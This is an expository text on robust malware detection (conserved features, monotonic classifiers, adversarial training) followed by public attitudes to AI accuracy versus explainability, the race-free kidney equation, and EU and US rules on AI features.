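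### Conserved features in PDF files

A conserved feature is one that an attacker cannot change without stopping the attack from working. Tong's team looked for such features in malicious PDF files. A PDF is a tree of objects, such as pages, images and sometimes small JavaScript programs. A detector called SL2013 records which of 6,087 common paths through this tree a file contains. One such path leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file. A later version, Hidost, merges similar paths and uses 961 features.

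The team found the conserved features by experiment.

1. They deleted the objects in a malicious file one at a time and opened each result in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a file does. If the malicious behaviour continued, the attack did not need that object's path.
2. They replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless file and tested again. A path stayed on the list only if both deletion and replacement stopped the attack.
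3. They merged the lists from many malicious files. They dropped a path if the number of files that could do without it was at least three times the number that needed it.

This left 8 features for SL2013 and 7 for Hidost. Past data alone would not have been enough to identify them. When the team used a standard statistical method to choose the 8 most useful features for SL2013, only 3 were conserved, and the method had to keep 510 features to include all 8 conserved ones. One conserved feature, the path to the file's pages, is impossible to fake but reveals almost nothing about whether a file is malicious, because harmless files need it too.

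A detector that used only the 8 conserved features was hard to evade but not very accurate. On ordinary files, it missed 11% of malware when the team set it to raise false alarms on 4% of harmless files. Simply checking for JavaScript missed 14% at the same false-alarm rate. Tong and colleagues therefore let the detector keep its other features, and used the conserved ones to make adversarial training more realistic. Their simulated attacker starts from the features $x_M$ of a malicious file and looks for altered features $x$ that solve

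$$\min_x \; f(x) + \lambda\, c(x_M, x) \quad \text{subject to } x_i = x_{M,i} \text{ for every } i \in S$$

Here $f$ is the detector's suspicion score, $c$ is the number of features the attacker changed, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each change, and $S$ is the set of conserved features. The team added the results to the training data as malicious examples, retrained the detector and repeated the process. Without the condition on $S$, the simulated attacker can delete the script that makes a file dangerous, and the detector learns to treat what remains as malware.

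To test the detectors, the team used EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDF files. It keeps the variants that the detector scores as least malicious and checks in the sandbox that the attack still works. For each detector, the table gives the percentage of 100 malicious files that EvadeML could not get past it.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | 2 |
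| Simulated attacks that can change any feature | 62 | 70 |
| Simulated attacks that cannot change conserved features | 87 | 100 |
| Simulated attacks that cannot change the JavaScript features | 100 | 53 |
| Attacks by EvadeML itself | 96 | 98 |

Without the sandbox experiments, an expert might choose to protect JavaScript, as in the fourth row, because it is the obvious target. This worked perfectly for one detector and poorly for the other. The detectors with protected conserved features also remained accurate on ordinary files, with AUCs of about 99.8% or more, though they missed somewhat more malware at very low false-alarm rates.

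Training on EvadeML's own attacks did nearly as well in the table, but the benefit did not carry over to other attacks. MalGAN, which adds features of harmless files to malicious ones, got past most of the detectors trained on EvadeML every time, but never got past those trained with protected conserved features.

However, an attacker could still manipulate the conserved features. In one attack, the team wrote certain names in an alternative encoding that another detector, PDFRate, failed to decode. A version of PDFRate that used only conserved features then caught nothing, while the version that also used other features still caught 98%. In another attack, malicious scripts were on paths too rare for SL2013 or Hidost to record, and some files evaded even the retrained detectors. The list of conserved features also depends on the attacks the researchers had collected, and about 14% of the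 malicious test files used no JavaScript. The researchers used the same sandbox to determine which features were conserved and whether an altered file still worked, so an attack that the sandbox failed to detect would have escaped both checks.

### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Attackers usually find it easier to add something harmless to a file than to remove something the attack needs. For example, a detector might weigh evidence that a file is malicious against evidence that it is harmless, and raise an alarm at a score of 1.0. A malicious file scores 2.0, and each harmless-looking addition lowers its score by 0.4. After two additions the file scores 1.2 and the detector still catches it, but a third lowers the score to 0.8 and the file passes with all its malicious code intact.

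*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) proposed monotonic detectors, whose suspicion score never falls when something is added to a file. With such a detector, the file in the example would score 2.0 or above no matter how many harmless pieces the attacker added.

Gimenez and colleagues prove a more general version for Windows programs. Write $P \preceq_M P'$ if an attacker can turn program $P$ into $P'$ using only a given set of changes, $M$. Let $\phi(P)$ be the program's features, $f$ the suspicion score and $\tau$ the alarm threshold. The proof assumes that no change in $M$ can lower any feature and that raising a feature never lowers the score. It follows that

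$$P \preceq_M P' \;\Rightarrow\; \phi(P) \le \phi(P') \;\Rightarrow\; f(\phi(P)) \le f(\phi(P'))$$

If the original program scores at least $\tau$, so does every program the attacker can make from it, however many changes it takes. The paper also proves that, conversely, any detector that resists the changes in $M$ is equivalent to some transformation of its features followed by a monotonic model.

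Finding features whose values attackers can only raise is difficult. The team picked 40 by hand, including the number of sections in a program, the number of functions it imports and signs that someone has removed a digital signature. They assumed that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code, as when a criminal rents malware from its author. An attacker with the source code can lower the number of imported functions by removing one.

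Proportions do not qualify, because an attacker can lower them by adding bytes to the file. If one byte value makes up 100 of a file's 400 bytes, appending 400 bytes with other values cuts its share from 25% to 12.5%. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features, contains proportions like this.

The team compared ordinary and monotonic models on both sets of features. They ran eight automated attacks, each limited to one minute, on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. The table gives each model's AUC on unaltered programs and the share of the 200 for which all eight attacks failed, both in per cent.

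| Model | 40 features, AUC | 40 features, resisted | EMBER, AUC | EMBER, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.6 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 81.0 |
| Boosted trees | 92.3 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| Boosted trees, monotonic | 76.2 | 100 | 92.7 | 73.5 |
| Neural network | 89.9 | 100 | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| Neural network, monotonic | 69.0 | 100 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

With the 40 features, making the boosted trees monotonic lowered their AUC from 92.3% to 76.2%. The monotonic model therefore ranks a harmless program above a malicious one about 24% of the time, compared with 8% for the ordinary model. An operator would get many more false alarms or miss much more malware. With the EMBER features, monotonic models were no harder to evade than ordinary ones, because an attacker could still lower some of the features.

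The choice of features seems to account for most of the resistance to attacks. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, resisted 98.5% of the time without being monotonic, and Gimenez's team considers it the best compromise. The team also tried discarding every EMBER feature that any of 1,033 example attacks had lowered. A random forest trained on the remaining features resisted every attack, and its AUC fell only from 96.2% to 95.2%. These models have no proof of robustness, and attackers with more than a minute per file might do better against them.

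Developers can sometimes combine vulnerable features instead of discarding them. If an attacker replaces one Windows command for creating files with an equivalent one, the count of the original command falls, but the total for both stays the same. ERDALT, a method for learning such combinations from example attacks, reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted attacks 96.0% of the time.

### When harmless content cannot clear a file

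A monotonic detector loses accuracy because no feature can lower a file's score. Suppose the threshold for flagging a file is 1.0, and a legitimate installer scores 1.4 because, like much malware, it changes system settings and contains compressed code. An ordinary detector might subtract 0.8 for a familiar publisher and a standard help file, which lowers the score to 0.6 and lets the installer through. A monotonic detector leaves the score at 1.4 and raises a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would let the installer through, but also any malware that scores between 1.0 and 1.5.

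In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured this loss on 224,965 Android apps from Google's app store. They trained detectors on apps from 2021 and updated each detector every month with labels for the 400 apps it was least certain about. They report results for the 30 months from July 2022. Their measure, F1, combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector that catches 40% of malware and is right in 40% of its alarms has an F1 of 40.

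| Type of detector | Ordinary F1 | Monotonic F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Herzog and colleagues' design | 48.1 | 38.4 |

No monotonic detector let any altered malware through, even when the attackers knew the whole model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. This attack, the strongest tested, got past nearly all the ordinary detectors more than 95% of the time.

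The new design, MalSets, lost about a fifth of its F1, less than the others. A text model turns every string in an app, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of numbers, and a small network reduces each list to 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the highest value across all the strings, then adds up these maximums with weights that cannot be negative. Adding a string to the app can therefore raise a maximum but never lower it.

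MalSets also uses every string in the app, whereas the other detectors shared a fixed list of 10,000 features. The extra features help because a monotonic detector that flags a malicious app must also flag any harmless app that contains all the same features and more. Herzog and colleagues estimate that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector uses the 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses every string. Restricting how features affect the verdict can therefore make a detector safer even when it uses more of them.

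Whether to restrict the features depends on how attackers behave. Without attacks, the unrestricted version of the new design scored almost ten points higher. When the researchers had an attacker alter every malicious app and also make it look unremarkable enough that analysts would not select it for labelling, the unrestricted version fell to 30.3, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. A developer cannot assume that the share of altered malware is fixed, because attackers are more likely to alter their apps if doing so works. The study covers only attacks that add features, not those that remove or disguise suspicious ones. Herzog and colleagues call removing features without breaking the malware an open problem.

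### Monotonic models in use

Microsoft began using monotonic models in its antivirus service in late 2018, after reading the proposal by Incer and colleagues. It reported in 2019 that these models detected less malware overall than its ordinary ones, so it ran both kinds. By Microsoft's own count, one monotonic model blocked malware that the others missed on about 200,000 devices a month. The company gave no false-alarm rate.

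Running a monotonic model alongside an ordinary one recovers some of the lost detection, but the monotonic model's guarantee may not cover the combination. If the system averages the two scores, harmless additions can still lower the average by lowering the ordinary model's score. If a high score from the monotonic model is enough to raise an alarm, the guarantee holds, but the system also keeps that model's false alarms. Microsoft combines its models with a further layer of machine learning and does not explain whether that layer is monotonic.

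More recently, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reported that most of its top ten commercial antivirus products resisted altered malware well, while certain other products were highly vulnerable. This result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the features the products use, because antivirus companies also rely on lists of known malware and on watching what programs do.

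### Easy to read and easy to fake

Microsoft's monotonic models do not use one of the most recognisable signs of a trustworthy program, a digital certificate that identifies its publisher. Any analyst can check that the certificate is valid. But criminals have posed as legitimate businesses to obtain certificates, and the ransomware LockerGoga, which encrypted industrial companies' data in 2019, carried a valid one. A rule that allowed only recognisable features would have let the detector treat that certificate as evidence that LockerGoga was safe.

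An attacker may be able to change a feature in only one direction, as with permissions on Android phones. An app has to list the permissions it uses, such as sending text messages or reading contacts. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) note in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* that removing a permission the app needs causes an error when it runs. Malware that makes money by sending text messages therefore has to request permission to send them, but it can also request permissions that are common in harmless apps. A detector can safely treat a requested permission as evidence that an app is malicious, but should not treat one as evidence that the app is harmless.

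A feature can also be hard to read but safe from attacks that add code. Nobody has named the 200 values in MalSets, and an analyst would learn little from them, but adding code cannot reduce the score they produce. A feature's security depends on how hard it is for an attacker to change it to their advantage while keeping the attack working. Recognising a feature doesn't establish how hard it is to change, but it can help people to work that out. An analyst who knows that a feature is a certificate can find out how criminals obtain one, whereas for an unnamed feature the team has to rely on experiments or a proof.

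This weakens the case for the second view in security, but it doesn't show that the first is right. London would accept an opaque model after trials in realistic conditions, but a trial of a malware detector starts to go out of date when attackers learn of the detector. London also wants checks to continue after deployment. These would reveal that the detector had become less accurate, though perhaps only after malware had done damage.

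### Explanations that help attackers

People whose files a detector blocks may have good reason to ask why. A small company whose installer sets off a false alarm loses customers and needs to know what to change. But an attacker could ask the same question and use the answer to get malware through. Li and colleagues conclude that knowing which features a detector uses is critical when attackers develop an attack on a copy of the detector and then use it on the real one. They recommend keeping the features secret, for example by choosing them partly at random.

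In the Android study, keeping the features secret made the ordinary detectors harder to evade, but most attacks still succeeded. Attackers who added random pieces of harmless code without knowing the features evaded detection 62.3% of the time on average. The rate rose to 82.8% for attackers who knew the features, and so could skip additions that made no difference, and to 96.4% for those who knew the whole model.

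None of these attackers got past a monotonic detector, so explaining it is less risky for its operator. An explanation would list only what made a file suspicious. The small company could then remove an unnecessary permission, but a malware author could not remove one that the attack needs. Explanations would still help attackers when they can get rid of a suspicious feature, such as a blank author field, so the operator would have to withhold those features or stop using them.

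If a detector does depend on secrecy, its operator could disclose the features only to independent auditors bound to confidentiality. They could check, for instance, whether the detector treats new publishers unfairly or relies on something attackers can easily fake, without telling attackers what to change. This would give outsiders some assurance about the features, but the small company would still not know why its installer failed. It would need a separate way to appeal, such as asking an analyst to examine the file and correct the result.

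Even an appeal gives an attacker information about the detector. MalGAN needs only the list of features and the detector's decisions, without scores or reasons. An operator that keeps its features secret therefore also has to watch for people who submit many slightly different versions of the same file. Microsoft runs its models on its own servers partly so that attackers have to test their malware where the company can see them.

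## Who decides which features are acceptable, and what they have chosen

The company that runs a malware detector usually decides for itself which features to use. When a hospital, an employer or a court uses a model, the people it affects have a stronger claim to a say, especially if Seth Lazar is right that power is legitimate only when the public can check how its holders use it. Since 2019 researchers have asked several thousand people how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. The answers depend on the setting and on how the researchers asked. These studies did not ask which features a model may use. Professional bodies and lawmakers have made some of those decisions.

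### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people, roughly representative of the population, who question experts and discuss a policy problem for several days before voting on it. In early 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, and a research centre for patient safety commissioned two juries, in Coventry and Manchester. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues report the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021).

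Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. One expert made the case for accuracy and another the case for explanation. The jurors then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and making a decision in criminal justice. According to the Jefferson Center, an American organisation that helped design the juries, the AI in the criminal justice case would decide whether to charge someone with a minor offence or let them join a rehabilitation programme instead. For each use, the jurors chose one of three hypothetical systems.

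- System A was right 75% of the time, less often than a human expert, and people could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B was right 85% of the time, about as often as a human expert. People could know which variables mattered to it but not how it used them.
- System C was right 95% of the time and gave no explanation.

The table gives the share of the 36 jurors who chose each system, in per cent.

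| System | Stroke | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full explanation | 0 | 3 | 19 | 42 |
| B, partial explanation | 14 | 6 | 56 | 36 |
| C, no explanation | 86 | 92 | 25 | 22 |

In the medical cases, nearly all the jurors chose the most accurate system. In the other two cases, at least three-quarters accepted 10 or 20 more errors per 100 decisions in return for some explanation.

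The jurors thought a stroke patient needs a fast, correct diagnosis and can hear the reasons later. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner only needs to know that they have won. Better matching would also waste fewer kidneys. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) adds that jurors saw little use in explaining a medical decision if the patient could not change the factors behind it.

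A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to do better next time or to challenge a wrong reason. Jurors doubted that any job has a single best candidate, so they saw less to gain from accuracy in recruitment. They worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in stroke diagnosis, although some hoped that a computer would be less biased than an employer or a police officer. One juror doubted that AI could judge anything as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend.

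Much of this resembles Vredenburgh's argument that people need explanations to represent their own interests. The jurors also largely agreed with Robbins that the need for an explanation comes from the decision. Only one thought an AI system should explain a decision that a human would not normally explain, and none wanted explanations in every setting. Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should set different rules for different fields instead of giving everyone a right to an explanation in all circumstances.

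Thirty-six people are a small basis for that conclusion, and the two juries did not always agree. On recruitment, the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. On the medical cases, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from someone who supports stroke patients, but on recruitment and criminal justice they heard only from people who would use the system. Hearing from a rejected applicant might have made them want explanations even more. When the ICO discussed the results with people from industry, some of them asked whether jurors would have been so ready to give up explanations in medicine if they had imagined receiving the wrong diagnosis.

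The contrast between medicine and other fields does appear elsewhere. The RSA, a British charity, describes its own citizens' juries in *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*. Participants worried that hiring decisions would go unexplained, whereas a main concern in healthcare was that AI would lack empathy.

### Wanting explanations but choosing accuracy

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 2,475 people similar questions in seven online studies, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. They first asked, for each of 20 uses, how important it was that an AI system be explainable, even if it was accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures.

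People wanted explanations more when the stakes were higher. On average, they rated explanation 1.49 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones in a representative American sample, and 1.52 points higher in a British sample. Ratings were also higher when the system allocated something scarce. These uses differed in many other ways, so the researchers also described the same use, such as allocating vaccines, with high or low stakes and with plentiful or scarce supplies. Both high stakes and scarcity raised the ratings. The system's accuracy made little difference. Whether it was right 60% or 90% of the time, people rated explanation at 3.72 or more on average.

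In studies 3B and 3C, participants had to trade accuracy against explainability for the first time. They placed a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. Zero means no preference, and negative numbers mean a preference for accuracy.

| | Study 3B | Study 3C |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 112 | 1,344 |
| Average position | −0.36 | −0.32 |
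| Change when stakes were high | −0.42 | −0.28 |
| Change when supplies were scarce | −0.30 | −0.15 |

On average, people chose accuracy, and they preferred it more strongly in the serious cases where they had most wanted explanations. Each person in study 3B saw every combination of stakes and scarcity, while each person in 3C saw only one, which made the contrast less obvious. Nussberger and colleagues call the effects of stakes and scarcity in 3C extremely small.

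The two findings are compatible, because people have more reason to want to check a decision, and to want it to be right, when an error would be serious. Nussberger and colleagues are still uneasy about the result. They use the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for relying on answers that nobody understands, and they point out that people were most willing to do this where an unexpected failure would do the most damage.

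The preference for accuracy was also weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the published statistics for both studies, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle, a small distance compared with how much people's answers varied. The slider itself favoured accuracy, because a completely explainable system with no accuracy is useless. The team adds that its instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it sound more attractive.

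### Surveys in which explanation came first

In Denmark, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) got almost the opposite result. Their *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* is a conjoint survey, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways at once, so that researchers can estimate how much each difference matters. In this one, 1,027 adults each made 12 choices among three AI systems for a hospital, and could reject all three.

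Whether a doctor remained responsible for the decision mattered most, with 46.8% of the total weight in people's choices. Explanation had 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance only 6.6%. Ploug and colleagues think performance counted for so little partly because none of the systems was worse than a doctor. They left out worse ones because they did not expect hospitals to adopt them.

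That cannot be the whole reason, since system B in the juries also matched a human expert and jurors still preferred C in the medical cases. The Danish figures allow a closer comparison. The survey gives every property a score, and a standard formula turns two systems' total scores, $U_X$ and $U_Y$, into the chance that someone prefers X to Y:

$$P(X \text{ over } Y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_X - U_Y)}}$$

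A system scores 1.106 if it is as explainable as a doctor's decision, −0.270 if it is less explainable and −0.836 if it gives no explanation. Performance adds 0.267 if the system is significantly better than a doctor and subtracts 0.319 if it is equally good. If two systems are otherwise alike, one that is as explainable and as good as a doctor totals 0.787, while one that is significantly better but unexplained totals −0.569. About 80% of people should then prefer the explained system. If its explanation is only partial, like system B's, its total falls to −0.589 and people should divide almost equally. But in the juries' stroke case, 31 people chose the unexplained system and 5 chose the partly explained one.

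This calculation is rough, because it treats the average scores as if everyone shared them. The remaining gap may come from differences in how much the two groups knew. Jurors spent days with experts and saw that system C would make 5 errors in 100 decisions, compared with 15 for system B. The Danes read only that a system was "significantly better", which might have suggested a much smaller gain.

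The results of an American survey also depended strongly on which options were compared. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to choose between imaginary visits to a clinic where AI would diagnose a rash. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI outperformed a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. Having a clinician present raised the chance by 18.4 points, more than the 13.4 points gained by going from AI as good as a general practitioner to AI better than a specialist. Performance therefore mattered most when people could end up with AI worse than an ordinary doctor, which fits the Danish result. The survey did not cover explanations.

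Dermatology patients' views may be closer to those of the Danes than to those of the jurors. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which these patients gave more weight to explainability (26.6%) than to accuracy (20.6%). About 42% said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their doctor could trace how it reached a decision.

### Doctors and buyers

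Doctors have their own reason to want explanations, because they are responsible for the decision and may have to justify it to the patient. In a survey of 170 physicians by Diprose and colleagues, cited by Van der Veer and colleagues, 88% preferred explainable AI. That choice involved no loss of accuracy, so the survey does not show how many of the 88% would still prefer explainable AI if it missed more diagnoses.

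Hospitals and companies usually choose a system before any doctor or patient encounters it. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people online to choose as such a buyer would. Each person chose a system for one purpose: diagnosing an eye disease, hiring, credit scoring or selecting offenders for rehabilitation. The options were the same ones the juries had considered, combining 75%, 85% and 95% accuracy with full, partial and no explanation.

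People again favoured accuracy more in medicine. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were about 1.9 times as high there as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. But the preference was much weaker than in the juries. The published coefficients imply that roughly four in ten would choose the unexplained system for medicine and three in ten for hiring. The purpose and the other conditions the team varied explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices. The participants were not professional buyers, and the study took them about seven minutes.

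Even a clear majority preference might be a poor guide to whether some features are acceptable. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, had about 9,000 Americans choose between decision-makers for bank loans and pretrial release. The decision-makers' profiles gave separate false positive rates for white people and for minorities. Respondents considered the gap between those rates but did not give it high priority. A rule against features that mainly harm a minority may therefore need a basis other than a popular vote.

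### What people were not asked

In all of these studies, people chose between whole systems with invented accuracy figures. They were not offered a choice between features that hold up when conditions change and features that do not. The ICO accepts that its juries' materials arguably overemphasised the accuracy of some systems and left out how robust they were.

That omission could reverse a juror's choice. Suppose system C is right on 95% of scans like those in its training data but only 60% of scans from a new machine, while system B is right on 85% of both. C is then more accurate overall only if fewer than about 29% of the scans come from the new machine. A juror who wanted the most accurate diagnosis would need to know that share before choosing C.

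Votes for an explanation don't show which features jurors would accept. System B might have relied on a ruler beside a tumour, and jurors would have known that the ruler mattered, while System C might have used only features that work in every hospital. The juries also did not vary the size of the accuracy loss. Caruana's readable pneumonia model gave up little or no accuracy, and with so small a loss jurors might well have chosen the explained system in the medical cases too. Some industry representatives who met the ICO thought that organisations blame technical difficulty for the lack of explanations when the real obstacle is money.

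### Recognising a feature without noticing that it is bad

Restricting a model to recognisable features protects people only if someone notices the bad ones. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested this with photographs of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI system labelled each scene dangerous or not dangerous. To explain the label, the experimenters showed five other pictures that supposedly had a similar effect on the system. The system was using a feature, such as a person close to the tracks, if all five pictures shared it with the original, but not if the five differed in that respect.

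Fifty-nine participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the system had done its job. The table gives their average ratings.

| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background of the scene | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The background did not affect the danger, so a system that relied on it might fail at another place on the line. Participants should have rated such a system lower, but they did not. Only 5 of the 59 clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 clearly preferred the same background and 40 showed little preference. When the pictures varied in distance, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, although a system that relied on the background would behave that way.

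The participants had all watched a video which warned that explanatory pictures can be too similar and that the system might then fail on other images. Müller and Klausing suspect that people judged whether each feature mattered to danger, which is an easier question than whether the system relied on it. They may have ignored the background because it didn't matter to danger.

The participants were novices and the system was imaginary, so a railway safety expert might do better. Other studies have found that explanations of this kind help people spot simple faults, such as a watermark on a medical image. Still, everyone in this experiment could have named the background and seen it repeated five times. As Adebayo's experiment also suggested, showing reviewers recognisable features is probably not enough. They also need to know what to look for and why it would be a fault.

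### Race in the kidney equation

American kidney specialists faced a clearer case because it involved a single explicit input variable, the patient's race. Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 equation calculated the filtration rate from creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. The equation included this multiplier because, in the studies used to develop it, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than others with the same kidney function.

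The equation's adjustment for race made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In the United States, a patient can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once the estimated filtration rate falls to 20. If the rest of the equation gave 18, the adjustment raised a Black patient's rate to 20.9, so the patient had to get sicker before waiting time could begin.

Doctors and medical students campaigned against the multiplier, and some hospitals dropped it on their own. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force that included patients. Over ten months it narrowed 26 approaches to five. It compared these on accuracy, as well as on whether laboratories could adopt them quickly, how diverse the underlying data were, and how each would affect patients' care. In September 2021 it recommended that every laboratory in the country adopt a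 new equation that does not use race.

Lesley Inker and colleagues developed the new equation and published its effects in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. They tested it on 4,050 people with directly measured filtration rates. The table gives the median error, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
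| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted again without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier without refitting the equation would have nearly doubled the size of the error for Black patients. Refitting the equation without the multiplier kept their error about the same size but reversed its direction, and made the estimates less accurate for everyone else. With all the equations, at least 85% of estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured rate. The task force judged this accurate enough, and preferred an equation whose consequences did not fall disproportionately on one group. It also recommended wider use of cystatin C, another substance in the blood. An equation that uses both cystatin C and creatinine, but not race, was more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups.

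The national transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equation had delayed. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of waiting-time credit, and that more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant. A lower estimate can also disadvantage a patient, for example by reducing the dose of a drug or ruling someone out as a kidney donor.

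A rule permitting any predictive feature, or any recognisable one, would have kept race in the equation. The task force had to decide whether race was an acceptable basis for the estimate, and then measure the effect of removing it. The limit was also easy to enforce because the only remaining inputs were creatinine, age and sex. It would be harder to enforce on a network that reads X-rays, which can recover race from the image.

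### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates classes of systems rather than single variables. Its main requirements apply to systems it calls high-risk. These include many systems that employers, lenders and police forces use, and AI in products that need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices.

Article 13 requires a provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that state, among other things, how accurate and robust the system is and when it may fail. The article does not require anyone to be able to name each feature, so a provider could probably comply with an opaque network and good instructions.

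Article 15 comes closer to limiting which features a model may use. It requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must guard against where appropriate. A provider might meet this duty by training the model to avoid non-robust features, or might try to filter out altered inputs, since the article prescribes no method or minimum score. It does not single out features that are robust but unrecognisable.

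Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The scope of this right is close to the division the jurors made. It covers listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, but generally not diagnostic devices, which count as high-risk under a different part of the Act. It can, however, cover decisions about eligibility for public healthcare.

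Most of this has yet to take effect. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The postponed duties include Articles 13 and 15. Article 86 is in a separate chapter but depends on the same high-risk category, so it is unclear how much use it will be before those duties apply.

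The Act restricts features more directly in its list of banned practices, which has applied since February 2025. It forbids systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or from personality traits. That would probably rule out a model like the criminality network that Durán rejects, even if it scored well on tests.

### Software that a doctor can check

In the United States, whether a doctor can check the reasons for a program's advice helps to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the program at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act (2016), software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

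- it does not analyse medical images or signals
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines
- it gives recommendations to a health professional
- it lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she need not rely primarily on them

In 2022 guidance, the FDA advised developers to describe the program's logic and the data behind it in plain language. A score that adds points for age, blood pressure and two familiar blood tests might pass. A sum of forty blood results that no clinician can interpret would be less likely to pass, even if the developer published every weight, because a doctor could repeat the calculation but not judge it.

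A developer who keeps to recognisable features may therefore avoid regulation as a device. This gives developers an incentive to avoid opaque programs, though the FDA can still authorise one after reviewing it. The incentive doesn't apply to programs that analyse images. Transpara, the network in the Swedish screening trial, analyses X-rays, so it would need the FDA's permission however well its results were explained.

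The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 is more lenient toward some programs that offer a doctor only one recommendation. The four conditions are in the statute, so the agency cannot remove them by changing its guidance.

### Discrimination by clinical tools

The American rule closest to the kidney decision is based on Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule in 2024, and it applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper charts and simple equations as well as AI.

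Since May 2025 the rule has required hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use input variables that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each such tool, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that concern gender identity but left these duties in place.

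The rule therefore requires more than information, because a hospital that finds a risk has to act on it. It does not prohibit the variables themselves, so a hospital can still use age to estimate the risk of breast cancer, for instance, if doing so does not discriminate. If a variable is troubling, the hospital might replace the tool, change how doctors use the result, or order a second test such as cystatin C.

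The duty to search works best for tools like the kidney equation, where race appears in the formula or instructions. A network that infers race from an X-ray has no such variable for the hospital to find. The general ban still applies to it, but someone would have to compare its errors across patient groups to discover a problem.
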